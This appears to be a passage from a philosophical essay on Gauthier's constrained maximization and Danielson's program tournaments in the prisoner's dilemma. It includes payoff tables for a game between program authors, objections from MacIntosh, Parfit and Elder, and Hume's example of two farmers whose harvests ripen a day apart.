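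A visible label also reveals less than code does. The environment guarantees that the label is accurate, but the label gives only an agent's general type. A program that reads its opponent's code can work out how that opponent would respond to it in particular. The simulated agents also meet repeatedly, remember past conduct and talk before they act, so helping another agent often benefits the helper later. The study is therefore better evidence about reputation and partner choice than about constraint in a one-shot dilemma.

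The reciprocal agents treated universal agents as trustworthy partners and hunted with them, as conditional cooperators would. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators would have robbed the universal agents, who never strike back, so the experiment did not test his design.

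## From agents who choose a disposition to designers who choose a program

Gauthier and Danielson both wrote about choice, whereas types in an evolving population spread or die out without anybody choosing them. Gauthier asks which disposition a rational agent should adopt for herself, given the dispositions of the people she will meet. J. V. Howard and Danielson ask which program an author should submit, given the programs it is likely to play. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but Gauthier's agent must later act on the disposition she adopts, whereas an author has nothing left to do after submitting a program.

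### Keeping a disposition after it has worked

David Hume told a similar story before Gauthier's about the farmer who gets help with his harvest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Hume imagined two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who gets help first has no selfish reason to return it. His neighbour foresees this and stays at home, so "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security."

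With the usual payoffs, a farmer who has already been helped gets 3 by staying home the next day and 2 by returning the help. *Rational Choice for Machines*, Christopher Morris's 1997 critical notice of *Artificial Morality*, recommends sequential dilemmas as the best way to explain why keeping an agreement is a problem. These dilemmas make it obvious that by the second day the farmer's disposition has already gained him all it could.

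Gauthier can explain why the farmer should want to be someone who returns help, since a neighbour who could see this disposition would help him. It is harder to explain why the farmer would act on it the next morning. The same doubt arose earlier about people who announce one of Nigel Howard's conditional strategies.

Gauthier sometimes answers that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. MacIntosh replies that this standard also allows the farmer to change dispositions. Once his corn is in, straightforward maximization is the more profitable disposition, so he should acquire it and stay at home. Only a permanent disposition would prevent this change. Everybody has a reason to want permanence beforehand, because nobody would rely on a disposition that its owner could drop. But for MacIntosh this shows only that it was rational to bind oneself. If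 one then cooperates because one is bound, one "has rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally."

According to MacIntosh, a constraining disposition could be either a mechanism, such as a hypnotic compulsion or a strong habit, that makes the agent cooperate whatever she prefers at the time, or a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. Gauthier wants cooperation to be both constrained and voluntary. MacIntosh argues that neither reading gives him both, because an agent compelled by a mechanism doesn't cooperate voluntarily, and nothing constrains an agent who acts on the new preference.

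Suppose Rose comes to value cooperating with such a partner at an extra 1.5 points. If the partner cooperates, she gets 3.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, she gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now better for her either way, so she is a straightforward maximizer with different tastes, and she no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. MacIntosh still thinks this is the better reading of Gauthier.

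*Practical Reason and Preference*, by Morris and Ripstein, introduces a collection of essays for Gauthier, several of which make the same point. Derek Parfit accepts that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act against one's own interests, but holds that acting on the disposition is still irrational. Claire Finkelstein argues that Gauthier can't avoid this result as long as he accepts the economist's view that preferences constrain rational choice. John Broome denies that an intention is a reason, because people can't create reasons by making up their minds. He thinks an intention still requires a person to carry it out unless she repudiates it. But people may often change their minds, and Hume's farmer has a motive to do so as soon as he has his harvest.

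### What an author does differently

A program can't drop its rule unless its author has written in a step for doing so, and an opponent can read that step too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests more generally that transparent agents may be better off if they can form irrevocable "action protocols" instead of always following the intentions they have when they act.

A program's author reasons conventionally. Suppose the other author has submitted a conditional cooperator. An unconditional defector would get 1 against it and a conditional cooperator would get 2, so the author should submit the conditional cooperator. A straightforward maximizer would make the same choice without needing a new theory of rationality.

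The author also doesn't need Rapoport's argument that players who think alike should cooperate. The standard objection is that one player's move doesn't cause the other's. According to J. V. Howard, most players in a one-shot tournament that the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran in 1983 seemed to accept the case for defection. But an author's submission does affect how the other program moves, because the other program reads it. Once the other author has fixed a program, the two sides of that dispute have no reason to disagree.

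Howard had dropped the assumption that players are rational. He regarded game theory as an attempt to define rational behaviour in games, and thought it had succeeded for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss but failed for the rest.

Danielson also wanted a conclusion about rationality. According to the publisher's description, the central thesis of his book is that his moral agents are more successful than amoral ones in crucial tests, "and therefore rational." Their rationality doesn't follow from their success without the premise that Parfit rejects. The tournament can show that an author does well to submit a cooperator, but not that cooperating is rational for a person in the program's place, who would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting once the other's move was settled. An author might also have good reason to submit a program that, like the islander in Parfit's example,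 ignores all threats. If that program then let an opponent blow it up rather than give up a coconut, we would not call the refusal sensible just because the author had chosen well.

Danielson could reply, as Critch does for FairBot, that a program written to defect would be a different program and would not have won the other player's cooperation. This is a sound defence of programs, but Hume's farmer must still decide the next morning whether he should return his neighbour's help.

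Danielson later described a smaller gap between Gauthier's question and his own. In *Which Games Should Constrained Maximizers Play?*, he presented Gauthier as an inventor in the tradition of John Rawls, and the constrained maximizer as Gauthier's invention, a new kind of agent that benefits from her moral constraint. He noted that *Morals by Agreement* ends with Nietzsche's question about breeding "an animal with the right to make promises". Morris and Ripstein, by contrast, take Gauthier to be explaining why it is rational to have abilities that ordinary people plainly have. If so, a good program design answers only part of his question, because people acquire those abilities by growing up among others, not from a programmer.

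### A game between two authors

We can read the scores from the earlier field of four as a game in which Bill and Rose each submit one program without knowing the other's choice. Bill's payoff comes first, and reciprocal cooperators recognize one another:

| Bill's program | Rose: unconditional cooperator | Rose: unconditional defector | Rose: conditional cooperator | Rose: reciprocal cooperator |
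|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Unconditional defector | 3, 0 | **1, 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | **2, 2** |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | **2, 2** |

The cells in bold are equilibria. They pair two unconditional defectors, two conditional cooperators, two reciprocal cooperators, or a conditional cooperator with a reciprocal cooperator.

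All of these equilibria are weak, meaning that an author could switch to another program without losing anything. If both have submitted defectors, Bill could switch to a conditional or a reciprocal cooperator and still get 1. If both have submitted conditional cooperators, he could switch to an unconditional or a reciprocal cooperator and still get 2. If both have submitted reciprocal cooperators, he could switch to a conditional one. If one author has submitted a conditional cooperator and the other a reciprocal cooperator, the first could switch to a reciprocal cooperator, and the second to a conditional or an unconditional one.

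Two authors who take turns revising their programs can therefore move from cooperation to defection and back, even if neither ever makes a change that lowers his or her own payoff:

| | Bill's program | Rose's program | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Reciprocal cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | 2, 2 |
| Bill switches | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | 2, 2 |
| Rose switches | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | 2, 2 |
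| Bill switches | Unconditional defector | Unconditional cooperator | 3, 0 |
| Rose switches | Unconditional defector | Unconditional defector | 1, 1 |
| Bill switches | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | 1, 1 |
| Rose switches | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | 2, 2 |

Transparency doesn't prevent this because only the programs can read each other. Bill has to submit his before he knows what Rose has written. If he expects her to submit an unconditional defector, nothing he writes will change its move, because it ignores its input. He may as well submit a defector too, and if Rose reasons the same way, both get 1. Transparency makes cooperation possible only if both authors write programs that use what they read.

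The reciprocal cooperator led the earlier tournament, which gives Bill a reason to choose it. If he thinks Rose might submit any of the four programs, the reciprocal cooperator gives him the highest expected payoff. If Rose reasons the same way, they both choose it and cooperate.

This argument depends on the list of programs. Philipps's rule that defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else would give an unconditional defector 3 and a reciprocal cooperator 1. If Bill thinks this rule is more than half as likely as the two conditional designs together, he should prefer the defector. He can't settle the matter by checking every possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Nigel Howard's hierarchy one can compare a strategy with all the others at its level, but that this makes no sense when any two programs can meet. What counts as success is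 therefore somewhat vague.

J. V. Howard also thought there might be no best program for all populations. He could describe an ideal population, in which everyone submits MIRROR. But no one gets to design the world, as Danielson later remarked, and a single author can't bring that population about.

Edward McClennen, another contributor to the collection for Gauthier, offers a way to choose between equilibria. As Morris and Ripstein summarize his essay, ideally rational and knowledgeable agents can treat their interactions as a practice with rules, and in many situations should coordinate on an outcome that benefits them all. Bill and Rose would then rule out mutual defection. If they both chose reciprocal cooperation, they would still have to coordinate on versions that recognize each other, because otherwise they would get only 1 each.

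### Choosing how to choose

Towards the end of *Artificial Morality*, in a passage that Morris quotes, Danielson argued that a player best advances his interests through "the manner in which he chooses" his principles (p. 189), rather than through the principles themselves or particular acts. The adaptable players described earlier put this idea into practice.

But two authors who submit methods of choosing principles are playing the same kind of game again, with more options. Morris and Ripstein report that Danielson thought Gauthier and others had oversimplified the choice of principles, and that modelling this choice became even more daunting once it was part of the game.

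In his 2001 chapter, he also suggested that rational agents may do well to reveal less about themselves than many theorists had argued. The game of Chicken illustrates this, though the example may not be his. If Rose can see that Bill's program gives way to defectors, she can submit a defector and get 3. If she can't see his code, defecting might get her 3 or 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, Bill can lose a partner by hiding his code, because a conditional cooperator has to check how his program would respond.

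### Objections to the method

The harshest reader of *Artificial Morality* was the Canadian filmmaker and critic R. Bruce Elder (1993). He wrote a review-essay for the *Literary Review of Canada*, which found it too technical and didn't publish it. Elder was charmed by the Prolog programs but called the book "sad" and "inhumane", and recommended it as a good primer on modernity.

Elder objects that Danielson's description of agents as "sets (generators) of actions" leaves them with no character beyond an ability to follow rules and a desire for their own benefit. If the robots differ from people in important ways, he thinks, Danielson has to explain what his experiments have to do with people's obligations to one another, and Elder finds no such explanation. If they don't differ, he thinks Danielson has a poor understanding of human beings.

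The publisher's description takes the first option, and says that people and their situations are too complex for studying the most elementary aspects of rationality and morality. This is a fair reason to start with robots, but it doesn't show that the results carry over to people, who are much less transparent. The results may carry over better to firms and countries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests could be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public.

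A result about selfish agents doesn't automatically extend to a mixed society, because the presence of less selfish agents can make constraint less profitable. In the earlier tournament, adding three unconditional cooperators put the defector ahead of the conditional cooperator. Elder therefore concedes too much in allowing that selfish agents are a methodological assumption and that if cooperation works for them, it presumably works for everyone.

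He also complains that Danielson treats benefit as a single quantity, although the pleasure of cooperating and the pride of acting alone may not be comparable. This objection does not undermine the prisoner's dilemma, which requires only that each player can rank the four outcomes. It is a more serious problem for the tournament, which adds up payoffs from different games, and as the example of the caps showed, the conditional cooperator can lose to the defector when the gains from cooperation are small.

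Elder's deepest disagreement is about what a justification of morality should do. Danielson asks how it can be useful for an agent to constrain itself, but Elder regards this as a question of prudence. Elder sees virtues as part of a good life, not a means to it. Danielson anticipates this objection and replies that he is only reducing some instances of "why be moral?" to questions about rationality, and that every argument has to start somewhere. Elder asks why it should start with reason, as if morality needed a justification and reason did not.

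Danielson was looking for non-moral reasons to be moral, and Morris explains in his notice what finding them would show. If the only reasons to be moral are themselves moral, it remains open whether someone who behaves badly is acting against reason overall. If there are also non-moral reasons, bad behaviour is a failure of reason. Even if Danielson found such reasons, Elder could still say that they were the wrong reasons for being good.

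Viminitz's *No Place to Hide* is closer to Danielson's outlook. It discusses Danielson's work together with that of the philosopher Richmond Campbell. According to MacIntosh, Campbell took constrained maximization to be a stable reflex that makes people cooperate with others who have it. A program is a particularly clear example of such a reflex. Viminitz also notes that theorists who base morality on agreement don't want their case to depend on a claim about evolution or history. Gauthier, for instance, did not suppose that actual moral principles came from a bargain. So the theory isn't refuted just by Elder's complaint that people become who they are through their relations with others, not as solitary choosers. That could be true of how people acquire morality without settling whether they have reason to keep it.

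The dilemma doesn't depend on selfishness either. Morris and Ripstein give the example of parents who buy larger and larger cars to protect their children. Each parent's choice makes the roads more dangerous for other families, who respond by buying larger cars too. All of them would be better off if they could commit to small cars, but concern for their children prevents them.
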